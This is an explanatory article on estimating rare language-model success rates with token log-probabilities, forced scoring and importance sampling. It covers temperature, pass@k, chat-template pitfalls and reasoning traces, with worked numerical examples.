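# Using token log-probabilities to detect AI capabilities that sampling misses

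## How a language model assigns probability to an answer, and what sampling misses

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any piece of text, how probable each possible continuation is. Developers and outside evaluators test these models for useful abilities, such as writing a working program, and dangerous ones, such as giving competent help with a cyberattack. They usually give the model a task, let it generate an answer, check the answer, and repeat. They measure the ability by the share of answers that are correct.

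If a model produces a correct answer only once in ten thousand attempts, or once in a million, a test that samples a few hundred answers will almost certainly find only failures. An evaluator who knows a correct answer and can read the model's probabilities can instead work out how likely the model was to produce that answer, even if it never appeared in a sample. Evaluators usually use the logarithm of this probability, called the log-probability. They use it to measure weak abilities directly and, in some cases, to forecast when a later model will have them in usable form.

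### Tokens, logits and probabilities

Language models read and produce text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words. Tokenizers split words in other languages into more pieces. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), twelve German words become 27 tokens.

Given the text so far, the network computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens of thousands of tokens or more. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

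P(token i) = exp(uᵢ) / [exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + … + exp(uᵥ)]

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i and v is the size of the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of only four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Because an exponential is always positive, every token in the vocabulary gets a probability above zero, even if it would be absurd in context. A model can therefore produce any answer in principle, so what matters is how often it would produce a correct one.

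An answer usually runs to several tokens. The model generates them one at a time, and each new token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next set of probabilities. The chain rule of probability gives the chance of the whole sequence:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₘ | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₘ | prompt, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

Each token's probability is at most 1, so the product shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer, and for long texts it becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. Practitioners therefore add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, and convert back at the end if they need to. Jurafsky and Martin follow the common convention of using the natural logarithm by default.

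Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.25 when the earlier ones are correct. That is fairly high for one token out of the whole vocabulary, but the complete answer has a probability of 0.25^10, or about 9.5 × 10^-7, slightly less than one in a million. In natural logarithms, each token contributes −1.386 and the sum is −13.86.

### Sampling and temperature

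The text a model writes depends on its token probabilities and on the method used to select tokens from them. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it produces the same text every time. In the ten-token example, if a wrong token has a probability above 0.25 at any step, greedy decoding will never produce the correct answer. Random sampling instead draws each token in proportion to its probability.

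Most systems adjust sampling with a temperature, τ, dividing every logit by τ before applying softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower values concentrate probability on the leading tokens, and higher values spread it more evenly. In the textbook's four-word vocabulary, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and cuts that of "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. At 0.1, "all" reaches 0.95 and sampling comes close to greedy decoding. At 10, the four words are almost equally likely.

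These shifts compound over a sequence. Suppose that at each step of the ten-token answer, the correct token has probability 0.25 and a single alternative has 0.75. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the correct token's probability to 0.1 and the whole answer's to 10^-10, making the answer nearly ten thousand times less likely than before. Raising the temperature to 2 increases the token's probability to 0.37 and the answer's to about 4.3 × 10^-5. Some systems also discard the least probable tokens before sampling, so an answer that needs one of those tokens cannot appear at all. The frequency an evaluator measures by sampling therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings.

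### Success rate and pass@k

The success rate, p, is the probability that one sampled attempt at a task is correct. If several texts count as correct, p is the sum of their probabilities, so p is at least as large as the probability of any one of them. If the ten-token answer is the only correct one and the temperature is 1, p is 9.5 × 10^-7.

An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds goes by the name of pass@k:

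pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The formula holds only if the attempts are independent draws from the same distribution. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises coding-agent evaluations that break this condition by counting the test cases within one submission as separate attempts.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) popularized the measure in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's early programming model Codex. They wrote 164 small programming problems, called HumanEval, and ran unit tests on each program the model generated. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each. Single-sample success rates varied widely between problems, and were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 for three examples in the paper. The table applies the formula to these three rates and to the ten-token answer.

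| Task | Success rate | pass@10 | pass@100 | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy HumanEval problem | 0.9 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 2 |
| Harder HumanEval problem | 0.17 | 0.84 | above 0.999 | 17 |
| Hardest of the three | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 598 |
| Ten-token answer | 9.5 × 10^-7 | 9.5 × 10^-6 | 9.5 × 10^-5 | about 3.1 million |

The best sampling temperature depends on how many attempts the model gets. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes each attempt less reliable but the attempts more varied, and variety matters more when only one of many has to succeed.

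### What a run of failures establishes

If an evaluator samples n attempts and every one fails, the natural estimate of the success rate is zero. The width of the usual error bar is proportional to the square root of p̂(1 − p̂)/n, where p̂ is the observed success rate, so it is also zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that an error bar of zero width wrongly suggests certainty.

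If every attempt fails, we can find a sound upper bound on the success rate by calculating which rates would make that many failures unlikely. A task with success rate p produces n straight failures with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 3/n. After a hundred failures, the success rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after a thousand, about 0.3%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend replacing the standard error bar with the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval. For zero successes in a hundred attempts, these give upper limits of 3.7% and 3.6%, which are slightly higher because the intervals are two-sided.

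Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the absence of a particular side effect from a trial does not mean the drug has none.

Ruling out success rates of ε or more at 95% confidence takes at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − ε) consecutive failures, which is 299 for ε = 1%. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) examines this stopping rule with exact probabilities. A task with a true success rate of 0.5% would still produce 299 failures in a row about 22% of the time, so such a run is good evidence that the rate is below 1% but does not show that it is zero.

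The detection limit of a test is the lowest success rate that its number of samples is likely to reveal. If "likely" means a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the limit for n samples is again about 3/n. The probability of the ten-token answer is less than one thirty-thousandth of the limit for a hundred-sample test. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) proposes sampling until one or two successes appear and recording the number of attempts. This removes the fixed limit, but the first success on the ten-token answer would still take about a million attempts on average.

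Sampling also cannot rank tasks by difficulty when their success probabilities fall below the detection limit. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) observe that when an event's probability is far below 1/n, the average over n samples is almost always 0, so it cannot distinguish 10^-10 from 10^-20. The natural logarithms of these probabilities, −23.0 and −46.1, are easy to tell apart.

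Forced scoring, also known as teacher forcing, measures such probabilities without waiting for the model to produce the answer. The evaluator feeds the model the prompt followed by the known answer and records the probability the model gives to each answer token, given the text before it. Developers score models the same way throughout training, using existing text. Current models process all positions in a text together, so a single pass yields the ten log-probabilities, which sum to −13.86. Sampling would need about 3.1 million answers, or 31 million generated tokens, for a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once, and seeing it once would give only a rough estimate of its rate. Forced scoring requires a correct answer in advance, and small formatting errors can spoil the measurement.

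### When a very low success rate matters

A one-in-a-million success rate is negligible for a single attempt, but software can make many attempts automatically and at low cost. At the success rate of the ten-token answer, a million attempts give a 61% chance of at least one success. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that attacks on a model's safeguards and attempts at hard mathematics and software engineering tasks often fail when tried once, but that the chance of success can climb quickly to nearly 100% with repetition.

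A rare correct answer is of little use to someone who cannot tell it from the wrong ones. One version of Codex solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with a single sample. With 100 samples and the unit tests to pick out a correct one, it solved 77.5%. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved only 44.5%. Low success rates are therefore most worrying for tasks where success is obvious, such as breaking into a computer system.

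Having many users has a similar effect, even if no one deliberately repeats a task. Some AI systems handle billions of interactions a day, according to Kazdan and colleagues, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that large-scale use can make improbable events certain to happen eventually. If a system handled a billion interactions a day and one in a thousand included the ten-token task, the answer would appear about once a day.

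The next model may also be somewhat better, and small gains per token multiply into a large gain for the whole answer. Raising the probability of each correct token from 0.25 to 0.3 makes the ten-token answer six times as likely. At 0.5 per token, the answer has a probability of about one in a thousand, and 100 samples have a 9% chance of including it at least once. At 0.75 per token, the answer appears in 5.6% of attempts, and that chance rises to 99.7%. An evaluator who only counted successes would probably record none for several models in a row and then a clear ability, although the probability had been rising all along. Researchers disagree about how many of the reported sudden jumps in ability come about this way.

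### Access to the probabilities

Whether an evaluator can use forced scoring depends on how much access the developer gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes three levels of access, using terms borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, evaluators can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal quantities, such as log-probabilities. White-box access covers the whole system, including its weights (the numbers learned in training), activations (the intermediate results of its calculations) and gradients (which show how changing the weights or the input would change the result).

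Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, likewise classify logits and log-probabilities as grey-box access. They say these quantities allow more accurate estimates of what a model can do, because evaluators can estimate its performance directly instead of from samples. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access, which does not include these quantities, as typical of most current third-party evaluations.

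## Computing the probability of a known answer

Forced scoring requires a reference solution, which is a correct answer written in advance, and an interface that returns log-probabilities for supplied text, which some commercial interfaces cannot do. The steps below apply when the model answers without reasoning first. Errors usually arise because the scored text differs slightly from what the model would write, or because someone mistakes an average or a ranking score for a probability.

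### Forced scoring step by step

Suppose the question is how many chromosomes a human body cell normally has, and the reference solution is "46". The evaluator then takes these steps:

1. Write the prompt exactly as the deployed model would receive it, including the special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins.
2. Append the answer and the token with which the model ends its turn.
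3. Run the network once over the whole sequence. The logits at each position are scores for the token that comes next, so the last position of the prompt gives the probabilities for the first token of the answer.
4. At each answer position, convert the logits to log-probabilities and record the value for the supplied token.
5. Add up the recorded values, leaving out those for the prompt.

Suppose a weak model assigns a probability of 0.0004 to "46", which is a single token here, and then a probability of 0.5 to ending its turn. The log-probabilities are −7.82 and −0.69, which add up to −8.52, or a probability of 2 × 10^-4.

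The softmax in step 4 runs over the whole vocabulary, not just the answers of interest. *JET* (2026), a method for choosing between candidate answers, computes the log-probability of a token with logit z as

ln p = z − a − ln[exp(u₁ − a) + exp(u₂ − a) + … + exp(uᵥ − a)]

where a is the largest logit at that position. Subtracting a leaves the result unchanged and keeps the exponentials from growing too large for the computer.

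Without the end token, the score would cover every output that starts with "46", including the wrong answer "46 pairs". Ansari (2026) had the same problem in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, which computes how likely models are to give each integer when asked for a random number. The score for "1" would have included "17", so Ansari multiplied each number's probability by the probability that the model stops right after it. Ansari counted several tokens as stopping, including the end-of-text token and a newline. Counting the newline is somewhat risky because a chat model may continue on the next line.

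Numerical precision also affects scores. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, scored small models on multiple-choice questions and then changed only which questions the computer processed together. This changed 0.8% to 6.4% of the models' answers when the models were compressed to 8-bit numbers, and at most 0.6% at 16 bits.

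### Chat templates, opening words and spaces

A very low score may only mean that the evaluator measured the wrong position. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, asked models to forecast how many of 100 readers would get a multiple-choice question right, and scored five permitted replies: 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The prompt quoted the question in full, including the question's instruction to answer A, B, C or D. In one case Qwen3-4B put almost all its probability on "A", because it was about to answer the quoted question first. The five permitted replies had a combined probability of about 5 × 10^-12. Many scoring programs rescale the options' probabilities to add up to 1, which would have made these tiny values look like a normal forecast.

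Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B failed for another reason. Their chat templates left out a final space, so the most probable next token was often a space. When Guo and colleagues began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the typical share of probability on the permitted numbers rose from below half to above half in all nine models they scored with this prompt. They recommend checking which token is most probable at the scored position, and letting the model continue from there to see what it is doing.

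If the evaluator supplies the opening words, however, the score becomes the probability of the answer given that opening, which the deployed model may rarely write. This can change the score enormously, because chat training concentrates a model's probability on very few openings. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 on grade-school mathematics problems, and its twentieth most likely 3.2 × 10^-7. Yet it solved nearly as many problems when the researchers forced it to start with a less likely token. A reference solution that begins with the twentieth most likely token would therefore score about three million times lower than one that begins with the most likely, because of a difference in phrasing.

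Spaces cause smaller errors that are harder to notice. Most tokenizers have one token for "17" and another for "17" with a space in front, and which one the model prefers depends on how the prompt ends. Ansari scored both and added the results, warning that scoring only one gives a plausible but wrong figure. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared two ways of tokenizing the space before an answer letter. According to Guo and colleagues, the choice changed accuracy by up to 11% and changed the models' ranking. The evaluator should also tokenize the answer as a continuation of the prompt. When Guo and colleagues tokenized each option on its own, the tokenizers of two of the seven models gave every option the same first token, a marker for the start of a word, so a score based on the first token would not distinguish the options.

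### Answer letters or full text

Many tests with known answers are multiple-choice, and evaluators score them in two ways. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, illustrates both with a question about what the Earth's core is mostly made of. In the letter format, the prompt lists basalt, iron, magma and quartz as A to D, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the four letters. In the full-text format, or cloze, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator scores the text of each answer, such as "iron", separately as a continuation.

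An option's letter is short and has few alternative spellings. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a test of knowledge about Arabic and Islamic culture, scores only the letters so that the length of the options cannot affect the result. But with this method the model only has to recognise the answer, and a model that knows nothing will still give the correct letter a probability of about 0.25. For detecting a weak ability, the full text is better, because its probability shows how often the model would produce the answer without seeing it first.

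Scoring by letter also requires the model to understand the format. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) reports that on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% with full-text scoring and 26.5%, close to chance, with letters. Some small models mostly choose by position. Abbas and colleagues found that SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% on two-option questions when the correct answer came first and 0.5% when it came second. With full-text scoring, it scored 47.6%. Stronger models often do better with letters. For Llama 3 8B on the harder ARC-Challenge questions, Gu and colleagues list published scores of 60.2% with full text and 78.6% with letters, both with 25 worked examples in the prompt.

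### Total scores and averages

Longer answers have lower total log-probabilities, so picking the option with the highest total favours short ones. Evaluators correct for this in several ways.

| Score | Calculation | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Total | ln P(answer given question) | Probability of writing exactly this answer |
| Per token | Total divided by number of tokens | Comparing answers of different lengths in one model |
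| Per character or byte | Total divided by number of characters or bytes | The same, across models with different tokenizers |
| Mutual information | ln P(answer given question) − ln P(answer given only "Answer:") | Measuring how much the question raises the answer's probability |

None of the corrections works best on every benchmark. Gu and colleagues tried all four scores on 15 models. For every model, per-character scoring was the most accurate on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, and mutual information was the most accurate on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

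Only the total log-probability converts to the probability that the model produces the whole answer. That probability is about one in a million for the ten-token answer discussed earlier, but the answer's average log-probability of −1.386 converts to 0.25, which could be misread as a one-in-four chance of success. A one-token answer with probability 0.1 has a lower average, −2.30, yet the model would produce it about 100,000 times as often.

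Per-token averages also depend on the tokenizer, as *Beyond Metrics* (2024) explains. If two models assign the same answer a total log-probability of −6, but one splits it into three tokens and the other into four, the averages are −2 and −1.5. Dividing the total by the answer's length in bytes removes this difference, but the result is still not a success rate.

Average log-probabilities can still show whether an answer is familiar to a model. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) measured the perplexity of verified answers, where perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token. In all four models tested, perplexity tended to be lowest for questions the model answered completely and higher for those it answered partly or not at all.

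### Several correct wordings

Because the success rate covers every correct text, one reference solution gives only a lower bound. If no output can count as two wordings at once, the evaluator can add their probabilities. Suppose the chromosome question yields these scores, each including the end token:

| Complete answer | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| "46" | 2 × 10^-4 | −8.52 |
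| "46 chromosomes" | 5 × 10^-5 | −9.90 |
| "forty-six" | 1 × 10^-5 | −11.51 |
| Any of the three | 2.6 × 10^-4 | −8.25 |

The evaluator has to convert the logarithms back to probabilities before adding them. Adding the logarithms would multiply the probabilities and give 10^-13, the chance of getting all three answers in three separate attempts.

The end token prevents double counting. Without it, "46" would score 4 × 10^-4, which already includes "46 chromosomes". Adding the 5 × 10^-5 for "46 chromosomes" would count that answer twice, and the total would still include wrong answers such as "46 pairs".

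The sum is still a lower bound, because it leaves out full sentences, other correct replies, and unusual tokenizations of the same text. A model can write "17" as one token or as "1" followed by "7", and Ansari scored only the standard version. When a test accepts only a short list of answers, the bound may be close to the true rate. But for a request such as "explain how vaccines work", any list of wordings could cover only a tiny part of the correct answers.

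Wordings compete because the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1. If a model shifts probability from "46" to "forty-six", the score for "46" falls even though the model knows just as much. Holtzman and colleagues named this problem surface form competition in 2021. As Guo and colleagues summarize it, generic strings take up probability and leave the intended answers with low and unreliable scores. Researchers still use the mutual-information score, which was a response to this problem. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), for example, applies it to three of its question sets and uses per-character scores for most of the others. The mutual-information score can help pick the right option, but it does not recover the probability that went to other wordings.

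Later work has also asked the model whether a given answer is correct. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a question with two correct answers, "Helium" and "Oganesson". A model is unlikely to produce the two equally often, but a perfect judge would give "Yes" a probability near 1 for each. In the paper's test on long answers, the model's judgments were imperfect, but most correct answers scored higher than most incorrect ones. With this method, different wordings don't compete for probability. However, it measures whether the model recognises a correct answer, and a model may recognise answers that it almost never writes.

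### Decoding settings

A scored probability applies to sampling at temperature 1 with no tokens discarded. At any other temperature, the evaluator has to recompute the probabilities at every position. Dividing the answer's total log-probability by the temperature gives the wrong result. The ten-token answer in the earlier example had a probability of 10^-10 at temperature 0.5, but the division gives a log-probability of −27.7, or a probability of about 9 × 10^-13, which is more than a hundred times too low. Ansari stored the logits from a single pass and recomputed the probabilities for 29 decoding settings without running the model again.

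Top-p sampling, a common way of discarding improbable tokens, keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities reach a chosen total. Suppose the total is 0.95, three wrong tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.07, and the correct token has 0.03. The three wrong tokens add up to 0.97, so the system drops the correct one. An answer that would have appeared in up to 3% of unrestricted samples then has a probability of zero.

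Ansari found a strong case of this in Qwen3-0.6B, which could give any integer from 1 to 30 at temperature 0.7. With top-p set to 0.95, only 5 remained possible on one computer, and 11 on another that rounded numbers differently. Effects this large were unusual. At temperature 1, the same top-p setting typically moved only about 3.5% of the probability from some integers to others.

Under greedy decoding, every answer has a probability of either 0 or 1. The model always writes the one-in-a-million answer if 0.25 is the highest token probability at each of the ten steps, and never writes it otherwise. An evaluator predicting what a deployed product will do should therefore recompute the score under that product's decoding settings. The probability at temperature 1 is more useful for judging what the model could do, since a developer can change the decoding settings without retraining the model.

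### Removing the noise of sampling

Probabilities also make the average score on a test more precise, even when the answers are not rare. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of uncertainty in that average. One is the choice of questions, since a different set might have been easier or harder. The other is sampling, since a model with success rate p on a question scores 1 or 0 by chance, with a variance of p(1 − p). For n independent questions with one sampled answer each,

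variance of the average score = [variance of p across questions + average of p(1 − p)] / n

If the evaluator records p for each question instead of a sampled 0 or 1, the second term, the sampling variance, disappears. Miller gives an example in which success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance across questions is then 1/12 and the average sampling variance is 1/6, so using probabilities removes two thirds of the total. On a test of 100 questions, the standard error falls from 5.0 to 2.9 percentage points. Sampling each question six times would remove five ninths of the variance, and no amount of resampling could remove more than two thirds.

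The gain is much larger for weak abilities. Suppose a model has a success rate of 10^-4 on half of 100 questions and 3 × 10^-4 on the other half, for an average of 2 × 10^-4. With one sampled answer per question, the standard error is about 0.0014, seven times the average. With exact probabilities, it is 0.00001, or 5% of the average. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions can reduce it.

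Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get stable scores. In the same example, a temperature of zero turns every success rate on true-or-false questions into 0 or 1, which triples the variance across questions from 1/12 to 1/4. In other cases, it also shifts the average score.

Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, saw a smaller gain in practice. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the same multiple-choice questions while telling it to play different personas. The standard deviation of its accuracy averaged 0.020 when it wrote its answers and 0.013 when they picked the letter with the highest log-probability. They still counted each answer as right or wrong, so their method, unlike Miller's, did not remove the sampling term.

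### Agreement with generated answers

An answer's computed probability should match its share of sampled replies if the evaluator covers the relevant wordings and uses the same decoding settings. Ansari checked this with 5,000 replies from Qwen3-0.6B. The computed probability of a valid integer between 1 and 30 was 0.150, and the sampled share was 0.144. Among valid replies, the most common number had a computed probability of 0.579 and a sampled share of 0.587. Sampling noise can explain both gaps.

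Agreement is weaker when evaluators compare probabilities with a single greedy answer. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) had models rate general statements and compared each written rating with the probability-weighted average of all possible ratings. The correlation ranged from 0.77 to 0.99 across models and questions.

On multiple-choice tests, either method can give the higher score. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that choosing the most probable option gave consistently and substantially lower accuracy than letting models write their answers, which also gives them room to reason. But a grading program may miss a correct written answer. In an example from *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a model writes "The correct answer is (c)" when the program expects only the letter. *TCMQA* (2026), a test on traditional Chinese medicine, takes both the written answer and the letter probabilities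 from the same run, which helps to separate missing knowledge from a failure to follow the format.

The gap between two models can also depend on whether they are compared by the probabilities they assign to known answers or by the answers they write. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) reports that two models with similar knowledge may score close together on probabilities and far apart on written answers. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) found the opposite for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, which assigned clearly different probabilities to human-written replies but wrote replies that overlapped with the human ones to a similar degree. One possible reason is that forced scoring conditions every token on the reference text, while in free writing an early departure from that text affects everything that follows. Forced scoring still gives the correct probability of the complete answer,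 because the chain rule uses exactly these conditional probabilities.

Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) tested in *From Understanding to Generation* whether scoring could replace generation for tracking progress during training. They measured how closely two kinds of score correlated with the accuracy of written answers as eight models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters were trained. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score and the accuracy rose and fell together.

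| Task | Choosing among options | Log-probability of the correct answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), full worked solution | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| GSM8K, final number only | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.87 | −0.58 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| Programming (HumanEval, six languages) | 0.86 | −0.19 |

On average, one programming test took 115 minutes with generated answers and less than a minute with scoring. But the log-probability of the correct answer was a poor guide except for worked mathematics solutions. With few training stages per model, none of the correlations in the last column was statistically significant.

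Part of the problem may be that Hangya and colleagues summed log-probabilities across the whole test, so the questions with the least probable answers dominated the total. If one answer's probability falls from 10^-6 to 10^-12, the sum drops by 13.8, although the expected number of correct answers hardly changes. Converting each score to a probability before averaging avoids this, but it does not help with alternative wordings of the answer or with wrong answers that gain probability as a model improves. The trivia result was negative because the log-probabilities of correct answers fell during training. Hangya and colleagues did not explain why they fell.

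The two mathematics rows use the same questions and differ only in the text that was scored. The correlation was 0.81 when that text included the reasoning steps and 0.13 when it was the final number alone. A model that normally works towards a number step by step may give that number a very low probability as its first word, even if it would usually reach it by reasoning.

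## Tasks solved through long reasoning or many actions

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before their final answer, so scoring the answer straight after the prompt can greatly understate how often they succeed. Agents are also hard to score because they issue many commands, and many different sequences of commands can usually complete the same task.

For a model that reasons first, the success rate is a sum over every trace it could write:

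success rate = Σ P(trace | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, trace)

Suppose the question is 17 × 24, the correct answer is 408, and the traces fall into three groups.

| Kind of trace | Share of traces | P("408") after such a trace | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct working | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.294 |
| Working with a slip | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| No working | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| All traces | 1.00 | | 0.296 |

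The success rate is about 30%. If the evaluator scored "408" immediately after the prompt, the result would be about 1%, as it is for the traces with no working. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) writes the same sum and gives it a separate symbol to distinguish it from the probability obtained by asking the model directly.

Scoring one complete worked solution doesn't solve the problem, because an answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the reasoning traces that reach it, and the score covers only one. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) points out that many plausible traces can together make an answer probable even if no single trace accounts for most of that probability.

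### Averaging over sampled traces

Nobody can add up all possible traces, but an evaluator can sample some of them:

1. Sample N traces from the model, stopping each one where the final answer would begin.
2. Append the reference solution to each trace and use forced scoring to find its probability.
3. Average the N probabilities.

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) derives this estimator for questions with exactly one correct answer string. Its expected value is the success rate. As in Miller's method, using the answer's probability after each trace, instead of sampling an answer and scoring it 1 or 0, removes the noise of that last draw. This step, called Rao-Blackwellization, never increases the variance. If several answer strings are correct, such as 8/5 and 1.6, the probability of a single reference answer again gives only a lower bound on the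 success rate.

A tokenizer may merge the last character of the reasoning trace with the first characters of the answer, so it matters where the text is split. Zhou and colleagues asked the model to put its answer inside a pair of tags, and they cut the trace just before the closing bracket of the opening tag. When they split the text after the bracket instead, training became unstable.

Suppose an evaluator samples 1,000 traces. After one of them the correct answer has a probability of 0.2, and after each of the other 999 it has a probability of 10^-5. The estimate is

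(0.2 + 999 × 10^-5) / 1,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10^-4

If the model had instead written one answer after each trace, the chance of no success would have been 0.8 × (1 − 10^-5)^999, or about 79%. Sampling would therefore probably have missed an ability that scoring found.

However, a single trace supplies 95% of the estimate. If one trace in a thousand is this good, a new set of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, and the estimate would then be 10^-5, which is 21 times lower. The standard error is about 2.0 × 10^-4, nearly as large as the estimate. A useful check is the effective sample size, the square of the summed contributions divided by the sum of their squares. It would be 1,000 if all traces contributed equally, and here it is 1.1.

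So the method still has a detection limit, but the limit now applies to useful traces instead of correct answers. If less than about 3/N of all traces are useful, the evaluator may well see none. Scoring also helps less when the trace largely settles the answer. In this example, scoring cuts the variance about fivefold, so 1,000 scored traces give about as precise an estimate as 5,000 sampled answers. Scoring would gain almost nothing if the probability of a correct answer after every trace were close to 0 or 1, while a single trace would be enough if that probability were always the same.

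The evaluator also has to average the probabilities rather than their logarithms. Averaging the logarithms in this example gives −11.50, which converts to a probability of 1.0 × 10^-5, while the logarithm of the correct average is −8.47. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, measured this effect on mathematics problems. For one version of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the average log-probability per answer token was −1.77 with one trace per question and −1.03 when they averaged the probabilities over 32 traces before taking the logarithm. Even the second figure is an underestimate on average, because the logarithm of an average over few traces tends to fall below the true value.

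Both sampling and scoring require access to the trace, and some commercial interfaces hide it.

### Importance sampling and its weights

In the example above, 999 of the 1,000 traces contributed almost nothing. Importance sampling spends less effort on such traces by drawing from a different distribution, called the proposal, that reaches the correct answer more often. The proposal could be the same model with a hint in its prompt. The evaluator then corrects for the changed distribution with a weight:

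success rate = average over proposal traces of [P(trace) / Q(trace)] × P(answer | prompt, trace)

Here P(trace) is the trace's probability under the original model and prompt, and Q(trace) is its probability under the proposal. Suppose useful traces make up one in a thousand traces under the original model and half under the proposal. If all useful traces have the same weight, that weight is 0.002, and each contributes 0.2 × 0.002 = 0.0004. With 100 traces, the standard error would be about 10% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 traces for the same precision.

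The best proposal would generate each trace as often as it occurs among the model's successful attempts. Every trace would then contribute exactly the success rate, so a single trace would be enough to estimate it. But computing Q(trace) for that proposal requires the success rate, which is what the evaluator is trying to find. Practical proposals only approximate the best one, and their errors build up over long traces.

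The weight of a trace is the product of one ratio per token. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) warns that this product has severe variance for long sequences. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the two distributions typically differ by about 10% on each token. Over 1,000 tokens, the standard deviation of the summed logarithms is 0.1 × √1,000 ≈ 3.2. Two traces one standard deviation apart then differ 24-fold in weight, and a few traces with large weights largely determine the average. To avoid this, developers often apply the ratios token by token in training. This approximation makes training steadier but no longer gives the probability of the answer.

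A proposal can also miss some of the ways the model succeeds. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage. Suppose two families of traces always lead to the correct answer. The model produces family A with probability 10^-6 and family B with probability 9 × 10^-6, for a success rate of 10^-5. The proposal produces A half the time but B only once in a million traces. The weights are then 2 × 10^-6 for A and 9 for B. In 99.9% of runs with 1,000 traces, B does not appear and the estimate is about 10^-6, ten times too low. In the remaining runs, one trace from B pushes the estimate up to 0.009, which is 900 times too high. The estimator is unbiased, but nearly every run gives about the same wrong answer. The effective sample size would not reveal the problem in those runs, because the traces that appear all have similar weights.

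Drawing from several distributions at once limits how much a single trace can raise the estimate. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method, which physicists call umbrella sampling. If half the traces come from the original model, Q(trace) is at least half of P(trace), so no weight can exceed 2. In the example, a trace from B would now raise the estimate to only 0.0018, but 99.5% of runs would still miss B.

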